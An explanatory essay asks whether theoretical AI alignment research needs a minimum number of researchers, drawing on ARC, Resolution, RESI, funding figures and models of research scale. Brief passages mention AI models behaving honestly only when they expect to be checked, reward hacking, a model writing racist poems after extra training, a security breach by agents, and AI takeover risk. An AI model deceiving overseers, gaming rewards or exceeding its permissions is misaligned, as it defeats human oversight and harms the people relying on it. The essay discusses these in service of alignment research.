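# Whether Theoretical Alignment Research Has a Minimum Scale

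## What is theoretical alignment research, and how small is it?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what the people who build and use it want. The problem arises because developers train modern systems rather than writing down the systems' goals. They adjust billions of numbers, called parameters, until a system scores well on a large collection of tasks. An honest system can earn the same score as one that has learned to act honestly only when it expects someone to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expects today's techniques to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

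Theoretical alignment research is the part of alignment research that works on definitions, proofs and mechanistic explanations. A mechanistic explanation uses a neural network's internal computation to explain why the network behaves as it does. Very few people do this work. Some researchers think the field is too small to make progress, and that a small donation to it is nearly wasted. Others reply that individuals and small groups have often transformed parts of mathematics or physics. To judge between these views, we need to know what the theorists do and how many there are.

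### Theory and experiment

Most alignment researchers experiment on existing models. They change something in the training, measure how the model behaves, and keep the change if the behaviour improves. This works as long as people can recognise the model's mistakes. It is much less clear whether the lessons carry over to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a cautionary example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Around 2022, a DeepMind team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team then trained it to write poetry too, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it would write horribly racist poems. People can easily recognise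 that failure and fix the training, but they can't count on recognising the failures of a system that outthinks them.

A theorist instead writes down a mathematical model of the future system and works out what must be true of it. This covers very different activities. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, is seeking asymptotic guarantees, which are theorems showing that a training procedure's chance of producing unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once training time and data are large enough. Its founders point out that such theorems exist for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then push real training towards conditions where those assumptions nearly hold.

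ARC instead wants an automatic method that analyses any network's arithmetic to estimate how the network will behave, much as a number theorist can estimate how many numbers in some range are prime without testing each one. *Returning to ARC* (Paul Christiano, 2026) gives the example of how often the model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure that rate by giving the model the problems, but nobody can work it out by analysing the network's arithmetic. Such a method would be useful for questions that no test settles, such as whether a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

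The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, models its approach on cryptography. Cryptographers used to patch their ciphers each time an attacker broke one. Later they defined security precisely and designed schemes that meet those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. RESI's founders hope to do the same for AI safety.

Worst-case theory is theoretical alignment research aimed at methods that would still work if alignment turns out to be very hard. ARC's researchers are unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down. This standard lets a few people discard most ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that it also rules out methods that might work in practice, since real networks may have convenient structure that an imagined counterexample lacks.

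### Why pay for a backup plan?

Even a funder who expects the favoured approach to alignment to work can pay for worst-case theory as a hedge, because the theory matters mainly if that approach fails. Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. On that estimate, existing methods probably do scale, at least in principle.

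Alignment techniques that share an assumption would tend to fail together. Techniques that shape what a model learns from its training all assume that developers can steer the outcome, so none of them works if very capable models reliably end up pursuing whatever the training process rewards. Monitoring assumes that people can recognise a malicious act when someone points it out. Tests for misalignment can reveal a problem without providing a fix. If the shared assumption is false, more money for these techniques would help little, but an unrelated approach could still work.

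Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If that chance is independent of whether existing methods break down, there is a 2 to 3 percent chance that they break down and ARC succeeds. Christiano's overall estimate, which includes some smaller routes to impact, is of the same order. He estimates that ARC's next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. These guesses deserve some discount because they come from ARC's head, in a post that also advertises its vacancies. The 10 percent estimate also depends on whether a group of ARC's size can make real progress. If it can't, the hedge is worth roughly nothing, however likely existing methods are to fail.

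Christiano also concedes that existing methods may be good enough in principle, but that developers may apply them too badly to prevent a takeover. Someone who worries mostly about that, he says, should work on applying the methods better instead of joining ARC.

AI companies have also funded hedges of this kind. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies a $7.5 million grant to outside researchers partly by the need for work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Much of OpenAI's internal alignment work is on scalable methods and the study of frontier models, where it has an advantage over outsiders.

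### A field without a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense of a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions that lets researchers build on one another's results. Scientists who have a paradigm spend most of their time on what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles whose form everyone in the field recognises. In complexity theory, for example, which studies how much computation different problems require, students learn the standard types of result and can then see what a new paper adds. Before a field has a paradigm, competing schools each start again from the foundations.

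Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* describes alignment as pre-paradigmatic, including agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and agents are. Researchers in these areas roughly agree on which phenomena need a theory, but they have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, so much of their work is looking for definitions.

Irving gave a similar picture when 80,000 Hours asked for alignment's counterpart to atoms in physics or Nash equilibria in game theory. One candidate was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. But Irving said that all such concepts in alignment have "holes and gaps" not found in the concepts of established fields. Irving takes some comfort from this, because the field is at most 25 years old and people have tried only a few approaches, so the right definitions may be fairly shallow. Gillen,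 in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, is gloomier. AI researchers, unlike engineers in most fields, cannot reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen. Gillen thinks that people must first fundamentally change how they understand minds, and expects the work to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon.

Newcomers to alignment theory often have to help decide what the field's problems are, whereas a field with a paradigm can give them problems to solve. This affects how many people alignment theory needs, because it is not obvious that a hundred people would define the problems better than five.

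### The groups at the end of 2026

ARC had two research staff in early 2022, according to its recruitment notice from that time. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations. Up to four temporary members have recently worked alongside the permanent staff. ARC was still recruiting in November, mostly through visits of about ten weeks. Christiano expects rapid growth, though doubling the research staff would bring it only to ten.

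Resolution is much bigger. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent and brings together researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. The founders aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, partly because they expect ideas from different areas to fill one another's gaps. Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The hiring plans may have sped up since then. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* advertisement describes an organisation growing to more than 60 staff in six months.

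Those 60 will not all be theorists, because Resolution is also hiring engineers, experimentalists and operations staff. It describes its programme as a mixture of theory and experiment. Its agent foundations team is plainly theoretical. The team's members, Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, are continuing a line of research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older nonprofit.

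RESI has three founders: Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to start the institute. RESI plans working groups and an active visitor programme but has not yet chosen the groups' topics or leaders, so its eventual size is unknown.

Many academics and independent researchers rely on grants. One of the largest funds for independent alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI put the total at more than £27 million, with typical awards between £50,000 and £1 million. Only part of this pays for theory, since the fund covers cognitive science as well as complexity theory and cryptography. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that backs the Alignment Project, has awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects under its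 own AI safety programme, an average of about $370,000 each.

A rough count puts at least 20 people in the field: ARC's five researchers, Resolution's seven founders and five agent foundations researchers, and RESI's three founders. The true figure is higher because this count omits the rest of Resolution's research staff, some theorists at Google DeepMind, and everyone who works alone or at a university. Still, the total would be in the hundreds rather than the dozens only if there were many unlisted academics.

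Coefficient Giving also funds safety work outside theory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that it funds Redwood Research, one of the outside groups that investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, with a $36 million grant. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, that grant is about as large as the whole Alignment Project, but only a third of Resolution's firm funding. Stan also reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Theory may therefore run short of people before money, and Resolution's founders already name the shortage of experienced researchers as a bottleneck.

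### How many people work on aligning superintelligence?

People began to dispute the size of the field openly in June 2026. The day after Resolution's launch, two people who work on AI safety published a forum post, *PSA*, under the heading "Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment". The only exceptions they named were ARC, probably Resolution, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They classed most other safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities or advising on policy, as indirect. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they had no firm view on where to draw the line between direct and indirect work.

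In a reply, one commenter estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The commenter counted people who study how to supervise models on tasks too hard for humans to check, how honesty generalises from training, and what goes on inside networks, because lessons from that work will probably still matter for stronger systems. The same commenter rated ARC's work among the most promising on the hardest problems. Another commenter asked why ARC's speculative attempt to explain networks should count when attempts that build on current interpretability methods do not.

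Another reply concerned the ambiguity of "aligning superintelligence", which can mean finding techniques that work for AI of any capability, or aligning only the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then have time to help align their successors. Far more of today's research counts toward the second goal, which is easier. The first excludes even some of the research on the original list, such as debate, a method studied at Google DeepMind in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, because it does not scale indefinitely.

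A still wider definition gives a larger number. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on what it calls iterative alignment, mostly in company teams that adjust models after initial training.

Estimates of the field's size are dozens of people, a few hundred, or more than 500, mostly because people disagree about whether lessons from current models will transfer to superintelligence. Those who expect them to transfer also count the researchers who study current models. The narrow count is the relevant one for the question of a minimum scale, because that question is about theory, and Irving says that AI companies do hardly any theoretical work.

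### From dollars to researchers

ARC advertises salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most of its researchers, with a midpoint of $275,000. If benefits, office space and administration add $75,000, a little over a quarter of salary, one researcher costs $350,000 a year. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* advertisement lists a higher salary, $451,000, for a senior engineer working in person at Resolution. The table applies the same proportional overhead to each salary.

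| Salary used | Full cost per person | People for $3.5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, lowest | $191,000 | 18 |
| ARC, midpoint | $350,000 | 10 |
| ARC, highest | $509,000 | 7 |
| Resolution, senior engineer | $574,000 | 6 |

These costs exclude the heavy use of AI models that both organisations plan to rely on. Even without it, sixty people at the senior engineer's rate would cost Resolution about $34 million a year, and the firm part of its grant would last roughly three years. At ARC's midpoint cost per researcher, a hedge of a few million dollars a year would pay for about ten researchers, which is twice ARC's research staff in September 2026 and a sixth of Resolution's target headcount.

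## What would it mean for a field to have a minimum scale?

A group or field has a minimum scale if, below some size, it produces much less than its proportional share. Suppose that 80 theorists would have a 20 percent chance of solving a problem. A few million dollars a year would pay for about ten theorists, whose proportional share of that chance is 2.5 percent. If ten would have a 4 percent chance, being small does them no harm, but if they would have a 0.1 percent chance, they are far below the minimum scale.

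Research policymakers usually call a minimum scale a "critical mass", a term from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium below its critical mass cannot sustain a chain reaction. Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, object that the analogy misleadingly suggests that a group below the threshold cannot do good research and that quality jumps once the group grows past it. They find no such jump. But a field can have a minimum scale without a jump if its output rises slowly at first and faster later.

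### Four claims with one name

People who say that alignment theory lacks critical mass may mean that one team is too small, that the whole field is too small, that the field is too small to finish in time, or that the field lacks something it can't acquire in small amounts. Resolution's founders make versions of all four claims.

The claim about teams is the most familiar. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a critical mass of excellent researchers, working in close contact, among what the grant will fund. The founders think science moves fastest when very talented people share a building and talk regularly.

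The claim about the field covers everyone working on the problem, regardless of employer. Resolution predicts that the largest gains from automating research will come from combining deep ideas that separate groups are now developing. If too few such ideas exist, merging the groups won't help.

Whether a field is large enough may also depend on its deadline. If organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they get six exchanges. The same field might be large enough if it had thirty years. More people can help when they can work in parallel, but some of the delay may be serial time, the calendar time that a line of thought needs however many people work on it. A team that must find the right definition before it can attempt a proof may not go much faster with twice the staff.

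The last claim is about indivisible inputs, which are useless in fractions. For example, AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with an outside group that has poor security, and a group with only half of a secure facility would probably get no access.

A field can pass one of these tests and fail another. Forty theorists at forty universities might be enough for a field, but each would work alone. A team of ten could work well together but, if it were the whole field, lack half the ideas the field needs. Eighty theorists in well-sized teams could still start too late, or never get access to the models they want to study. A lone theorist inside an AI company might have that access but no one to discuss theory with.

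The remedies differ as well. Hiring helps a team that is too small, but a field short of ideas may need new groups with new approaches. A field short of serial time needs to start earlier or push the deadline back. A group that lacks an indivisible input may be able to borrow it. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with smaller organisations, though its founders don't know how this would fit with the security needed for full access to frontier models.

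### Two success curves

A success curve gives the chance that a research programme succeeds as a function of how many people work on it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, requires such a curve to start at zero, rise with each added worker and level off at a ceiling, which is the programme's chance of success when human effort is no longer the limit. Even these mild conditions do not always hold. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that too many field observers could disturb the animals they are studying, so that adding more would eventually lower the chance of success.

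Kitcher considers two shapes. A concave curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, speeds up once enough workers have gathered, and flattens near the ceiling. With n for the number of researchers, here is an example of each, as a share of the best attainable chance:

- Concave: 1 − exp(−n/40)
- S-shaped: n⁴/(n⁴ + 40⁴)

| Researchers | Concave: share of best chance | Concave: points added by one more person | S-shaped: share of best chance | S-shaped: points added by one more person |
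|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 1.9 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 40 | 63% | 0.9 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 80 | 86% | 0.3 | 94% | 0.3 |

The numbers, including the 40 and the fourth power, are illustrative and are not estimates for alignment. Each percentage is a share of the chance of success a programme would have with unlimited staff. If that chance were 20 percent, ten researchers would have a 4.4 percent chance on the concave curve and a 0.08 percent chance on the S-shaped one.

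A small field produces little only if its output follows the S-shaped curve. On that curve, ten people achieve less than a two-hundredth of what eighty do. On the concave curve, they achieve about a quarter, which is twice their proportional share. Even on the S-shaped curve, no single number marks the minimum. Increasing returns, where each added researcher contributes more than the one before, end at about 35 people, but the average contribution per person keeps rising until about 53.

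Each formula matches a simple story about research. The concave curve results if the problem is solvable and each researcher independently has about a 2.5 percent chance of solving it. A fourth power appears if success requires four separate results and the chance of getting each one grows in proportion to the staff. Doubling a small staff then doubles each of the four chances and multiplies the chance of getting all four by sixteen. On the S-shaped curve, going from 10 people to 20 multiplies the share by about fifteen, from 0.4 to 5.9 percent.

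So the shape of the curve depends a lot on whether the field's research bets are alternatives or components of one solution. Resolution's founders call their programme a portfolio in which any single success would increase confidence in alignment, and a collection of alternatives gives a concave curve. But they also expect that research on how networks learn will show when to intervene in training, and that research on how to supervise AI will show what behaviour to aim for. If a solution needs both, either one alone may be worth little, and the curve is more likely to be S-shaped.

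### Where increasing returns could come from

A group of N people contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs of collaborators. Five people make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and eighty make 3,160. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) models university research groups using this count. If each person contributes an amount a alone and each pair adds b, total output is aN + bN(N−1)/2. Output per person is a + b(N−1)/2, which rises steadily as the group grows.

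It can't rise forever, because nobody collaborates closely with eighty colleagues. Kenna and Berche suppose that a group breaks into subgroups beyond some size, N_c, after which newcomers raise output per person only a little. They then ask where one new researcher would add the most. In a group larger than N_c, a newcomer adds a roughly constant amount. In a smaller group, a newcomer adds more as the group grows, and beyond N_c/2 adds more than they would in a large group. They call N_c/2 the critical mass and estimate it at about six people for applied mathematics.

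This definition applies to one group, not to a field, and it is much weaker than the name suggests, because people in a group below N_c/2 still produce something alone. Suppose each pair adds a tenth of what one person produces alone. Then each member of a group of five produces 1.2 times as much as a person working alone, and each member of a group of ten produces 1.45 times as much. The smaller group is less efficient but far from worthless. Pairs could produce something like the bottom of the S-shaped curve only if people achieved almost nothing alone.

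Specialisation could produce a steeper curve. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Scientific Teamwork* links the growth of research teams to a knowledge frontier that has become harder to expand. Alignment theory draws on complexity theory, learning theory and game theory, and few people know all three well. Resolution gives the example of debate between AI systems. A game theorist might prove that debate is safe once the systems reach equilibrium, but the proof is useless if training never gets them there. Someone who understands training has to work on the same problem.

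That doesn't mean every specialist must join the field. Resolution's founders also point out that one line of alignment research has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, which outside complexity theorists may be able to settle. A small field can get help from outside specialists when it can state its questions in their terms, but it is harder to get their help with a question that nobody has yet managed to state.

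The need for critics is a weaker argument for large scale, although critics are clearly valuable. If each reader independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting a flaw in a proof, the chance that everyone misses it is 70 percent with one reader, 17 percent with five, and 3 percent with ten. The first few critics therefore provide most of the benefit. This is a reason not to work alone, but it gives little support for a minimum of forty.

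Fixed costs are easier to put in dollars. Suppose a secure computing facility costs $2 million a year. For a group of five, that is $400,000 per person, more than the $350,000 that a researcher costs at ARC's midpoint salary. For a group of eighty, it is $25,000 per person. Resolution expects to spread the cost of security over many lines of research in this way, and expects one large organisation to raise money more easily than several small ones. Fixed costs make small groups more expensive per researcher without making their ideas worse. A theorist who works with pen and paper, or with models that anyone can rent, may not need the facility.

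### What favours small groups

Larger groups spend more time coordinating. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* adds "social loafing", people's tendency to put in less effort when they belong to a group. Berche and colleagues put more weight on coordination, because people can maintain only so many working relationships. In their model, output per person still rises as a large group grows, but each new member raises it by less than in a small group.

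Resolution concedes that small alignment teams owe some of their success to research focus, opinionated leadership and low coordination overhead. It tries to preserve these advantages by giving each research director substantial autonomy over direction, culture and hiring. If that works, an organisation of sixty people could share fixed costs while its members still work in small teams.

Close contact can also make people agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers who disagree about whether a new treatment is better than the old one. Their confidence that it is better is 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who favour it test it and both get mildly discouraging results. After all four see these results, even the most optimistic is only 46 percent confident. They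 all return to the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. Zollman calculates a 16 percent chance of this outcome. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their confidence would have fallen only to about 56 percent and the tests would have continued.

Zollman then simulated small research communities with different patterns of communication. When researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, they found the better method more often than when everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer. A field with a deadline might reasonably accept the extra risk of error in exchange for speed.

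The ring's advantage is fragile. Zollman had given the better method a success rate of 50.1 percent, against 50 percent for its rival. When Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, raised the better method's rate to 51 percent, the ring's lead among six researchers shrank to about two percentage points, and at 53 percent it vanished. They found a clear benefit from limiting communication only when researchers were few, each round brought little data, and the rival theories were hard to tell apart. They still endorse maintaining a range of opinions for a while, but they call cutting communication a poor recommendation.

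Alignment theory looks loosely like the difficult case, with few researchers and little decisive evidence. But Zollman assumes that researchers can test a method repeatedly, that each test gives a measurable payoff, and that everyone knows in advance the few success rates the new method might have. Theorists choosing between two definitions of an agent have no such tests, payoffs or known success rates. The model is still a decent reason for a small field to keep several approaches going, though only a weak one for stopping its groups from talking to each other.

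Groups that don't talk may also duplicate one another's work, and the problem grows with the field. Suppose there are ten promising ideas and each researcher picks one at random. Five researchers will cover about four ideas on average, and twenty will cover about nine, so the extra fifteen people add only five ideas. Some duplication helps catch errors, but the rest is one reason to expect a concave curve. Another is that researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes diminishing returns to research as the mainstream view, though not a universal one.

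### Dividing researchers between approaches

A hedge has to compete for people with the favoured approach. Kitcher illustrated this choice with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more promising, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the community would have done better to divide its members between the two methods.

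With concave curves, Kitcher derives the best split. If N chemists are available, p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' ceilings, and k measures how quickly each method responds to extra people, the number who should use the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

With the concave curve from the table, where k is 1/40, and ceilings of 60 percent for crystallography and 30 percent for model-building, 54 out of 80 chemists should use crystallography and 26 should build models. If there are fewer than 28 chemists, all of them should use crystallography. So a small community can be right to neglect its second-best approach even when neither approach has increasing returns.

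S-shaped curves create another obstacle. Kitcher supposes that the chemists want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If the ceilings stay the same and each method reaches its ceiling at 40 people under Kitcher's S-shaped formula, each of 80 chemists using crystallography has a 0.75 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who leaves alone to build models has a chance of about 0.06 percent. Twenty would have to leave together to match their original chance. Nobody wants to go first, so the neglected method can stay below its minimum scale even though a larger group would do well there. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole staff at once.

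*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that science already spreads people well across research programmes because it credits a discovery to whoever makes it first. However, *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) notes that Strevens's argument requires each added researcher to contribute less than the one before. That requirement rules out increasing returns, so the argument can't count as evidence against a minimum scale.

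Muldoon and Weisberg also criticise Kitcher and Strevens for assuming that scientists choose from a fixed list of projects, know how many people are working on each, and know every project's success curve. To test the assumption about numbers, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one that needed more people. When the scientists could see everyone's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the better division of labour. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easier one. When they could see only their near neighbours, nobody worked on the harder project. This happened because scientists who saw few colleagues underestimated how crowded the easier project was.

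The fixed list of projects is a bigger problem for alignment theory. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) points out that the people who develop existing theories are also needed to invent new ones, and that earlier models leave this work out. In a field still looking for its basic concepts, invention is much of the work. Kitcher's chemists had two known methods, and he assumes they could recognise a correct answer. Theorists looking for the right definition of an agent have no list of methods to choose from, and they may disagree about whether a proposed definition is right.

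## Why do alignment researchers disagree about scale?

Resolution's founders want to address this uncertainty by trying many approaches at once inside one large organisation. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that adding strong theorists hardly brings a solution closer, because each one pursues a new direction. Both sides think the field has few people and no agreed concepts, and both worry that superintelligence will arrive before the work is done. They disagree about how much additional theorists help those already working on the problem.

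### The case for one large organisation

Resolution's founders say that no existing nonprofit in alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models, and that doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult. They conclude that the work needs engineering on a scale that small nonprofits struggle to provide.

The failure of small groups is only weak evidence for a minimum scale, because small groups would usually fail even without one. If the best attainable chance of success is 20 percent, ten theorists would fail 95.6 percent of the time on the illustrative concave curve and 99.9 percent of the time on the S-shaped one. Someone who considered the two curves equally likely and then saw five independent groups of ten fail should raise the probability of the S-shaped curve to only about 56 percent.

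Aschenbrenner (2023) made a similar point about the whole field in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. The field then had perhaps 300 researchers, compared with at least 100,000 in machine learning. He argued that so little effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the field's failure to solve alignment tells us almost nothing about whether alignment is solvable.

Failing to find good theory also differs from failing to get companies to use it. A group could prove a valuable theorem and still lack the engineers to test it on a large model. That would be a shortage of an indivisible input, which the group might fix by borrowing engineers.

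Another argument for scale is that partial results in one area can fill gaps in another. Resolution lists five broad areas: supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check, learning theory, ARC's style of mechanistic explanation, game theory (including agent foundations), and the "personas" that models adopt. If two areas complement each other, neither has to solve its whole problem. For example, agent foundations researchers might never complete their theory of agents, but someone could still combine one of their ideas with an existing training method. Researchers can also warn one another about obstacles, since a difficulty that one team notices may affect other teams that have missed it.

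Combining partial results from different areas could produce increasing returns. Suppose each area has a 30 percent chance of a partial result, and any two partial results have a 10 percent chance of fitting together. Two areas make one pair, so the expected number of useful combinations is 0.009. Five areas make ten pairs, so the expected number is 0.09, which is ten times as many from two and a half times as many areas.

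But this argument for a larger field doesn't show that everyone needs the same employer. Results from different organizations would fit together just as well, and Resolution plans to publish openly by default.

The case for a single employer depends more on speed. In June 2026, Irving told Reed (2026) that he expected full superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though he allowed that it could take 10 to 20. Over two to three years, groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so six times at most, while colleagues who talk every week would have more than a hundred conversations. Most of those conversations would change nothing, since a proof can take months, but a theorist might hear about a dead end before spending half a year on it. The founders' main example is their own experience of working together across the AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus. That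 experience is relevant, but it is a single case, judged by the people who chose to merge.

Frequent contact is also possible with fewer than eighty people. Two theorists from different areas could share an office, and ARC already hosts visitors for about ten weeks at a time. Resolution needs a large staff because it wants frequent contact across many areas at once. Forty to eighty people spread over five areas would give each area 8 to 16, including engineers and operations staff, while ten people would give each area only two. A group of ten might do better to pick two areas that seem likely to fit together.

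The founders admit that their argument about security and fundraising is cruder. Besides the shared costs, they worry that an AI company may not be free to decide who can use its strongest models, so an outside group may have to satisfy other parties too. They also want to buy large amounts of AI assistance, and they think a single organisation could raise the money more easily. These are good reasons for a group that needs frontier models to grow or find a large partner, but they give a theorist who doesn't need those models much less reason to join.

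Resolution's grant announcement makes a more modest claim than the phrase "critical mass" suggests. The founders expect great research to continue in universities and smaller nonprofits, but they say AI developers move faster, with more resources and tighter feedback loops. Their argument is mostly that small groups are too slow to finish in time. They also plan to pass some of their grant on to outside researchers, and they say they will encourage funders to support smaller organisations. The announcement therefore doesn't support the view that a small grant to theory is nearly worthless.

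Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described Resolution's portfolio as "under-resourced research bets". That description fits a concave success curve, on which a small donation does the most good when a bet is under-resourced, but it also fits an S-shaped curve, on which a small donation may do very little until somebody else makes a large one.

### Can a large organisation keep the advantages of small teams?

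Resolution hopes that a federated structure will preserve the focus and low overhead of small teams. A handful of research directors will report to Irving but run their own areas, and the final list of areas will depend on who takes the jobs. The founders believe that safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, partly because urgent work draws people away from unusual ideas, and they worry that the same could happen at Resolution.

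Under this design, the large organisation gives its small teams engineers, security, money and nearby colleagues. This is consistent with the view that the thinking itself has a low minimum scale, but turning the results into something an AI company can use has a higher one.

Directors who control their own hiring and culture can protect an unpopular idea, but they can also ignore other teams. If they mostly ignore one another, Resolution will be several small groups with a shared payroll, but constant collaboration will bring back some of the overhead that small teams avoid.

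A large employer may also grow without making the field larger. The founders acknowledge that they may compete with other organisations for the same experienced researchers and don't currently plan to take on people who need substantial mentoring. If one of ARC's five researchers moved to Resolution, ARC would lose a fifth of its research staff, Resolution's headcount would barely change, and the field would have as many theorists as before. The move would be worthwhile only if that person became much more productive in the larger organisation.

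### Does a paradigm need many viewpoints?

Some people in the field favour growth for a different reason. They argue that when nobody knows which concepts are right, a paradigm can form only after people with many viewpoints have tried many approaches and one works so well that other researchers adopt it. Five people who share a background might all overlook the approach that an outsider would try first.

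This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't imply increasing returns. Suppose that each approach independently has a 3 percent chance of producing a paradigm. Five approaches then have a 14 percent chance of producing at least one, twenty have a 46 percent chance, and fifty have a 78 percent chance. Each additional approach adds less than the one before it. The first adds 3 percentage points, and the twenty-first adds about 1.6.

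Theoretical alignment research could still have a minimum scale if a new paradigm needs an audience. John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, has advised people in pre-paradigmatic fields to put a lot of effort into explaining how they see the problem. If paradigms spread mainly through explanation, a tiny field may have too few listeners. Kuhn's account gives this worry less support, because he thought a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that practitioners already recognise as acute. On this account, a theorist who wants to found a paradigm should solve a problem that rival camps already care about. That requires a few rival camps patient enough to check the answer, and alignment already has several.

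More people may not bring more viewpoints. People in the alignment field argued about this when the field had, by one estimate, about 150 full-time technical researchers. One side wanted tens of thousands of people to work on alignment for decades, and expected some of them to invent new research agendas. The other side replied that most newcomers join existing agendas because they need mentors and a coherent community, and that a larger community puts more pressure on its members to conform. One participant reported that promising new directions had become rarer over five years of growth, and that leading researchers often complained that their research environment had got worse.

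Those reports don't show that growth caused the decline. The first people to enter a strange new field may be unusually inventive, and later arrivals have less need to invent an agenda when they can join one. Still, the exchange reveals a weakness in the argument for large numbers, which is that the benefit comes from the number of different approaches. Ten people with ten approaches may explore more than a hundred people with three, although the ten can't easily develop each approach very far.

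### What if researchers don't "stack"?

Soares doubts that more people would develop each approach much faster. In 2023 he wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", by which he meant that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people would let it finish in about a quarter of the time. He saw no synergy between Christiano's research programme and that of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy later each began a new programme without speeding up the others. Soares thought that assistants and good support might make one leading researcher about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, but none had worked.

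Soares argues that the space of possible ideas is enormous and that people need an intuition to guide them through it. Few people have a promising intuition about alignment, and any two who do will probably have different ones. He considers this variety healthy and thinks new fields often grow this way. But it means that a newly hired theorist, however brilliant, usually starts a new line of research from scratch.

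He illustrates the problem with a toy model in which every leading researcher's path succeeds, but only after 30 years. If a hundred people start today instead of one, the field gets a hundred answers instead of one, but it still waits 30 years for the first. Adding a researcher next year doesn't help, because that path will finish a year after the first.

One reply is that research doesn't take a fixed amount of time. Suppose instead that each path has the same small chance of succeeding in any given month, and takes 30 years on average. With n independent paths, the expected wait for the first success is 30/n years, so ten researchers on separate paths do as well as a team of ten whose efforts add up perfectly. But under this assumption, a path begun today is as close to success as one with decades of work behind it. A compromise is to require ten years of groundwork on each path, followed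 by a random wait that averages 20 years. The table gives the expected number of years until the first success.

| Independent paths | Exactly 30 years each | Random, averaging 30 years | Ten years of groundwork, then random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

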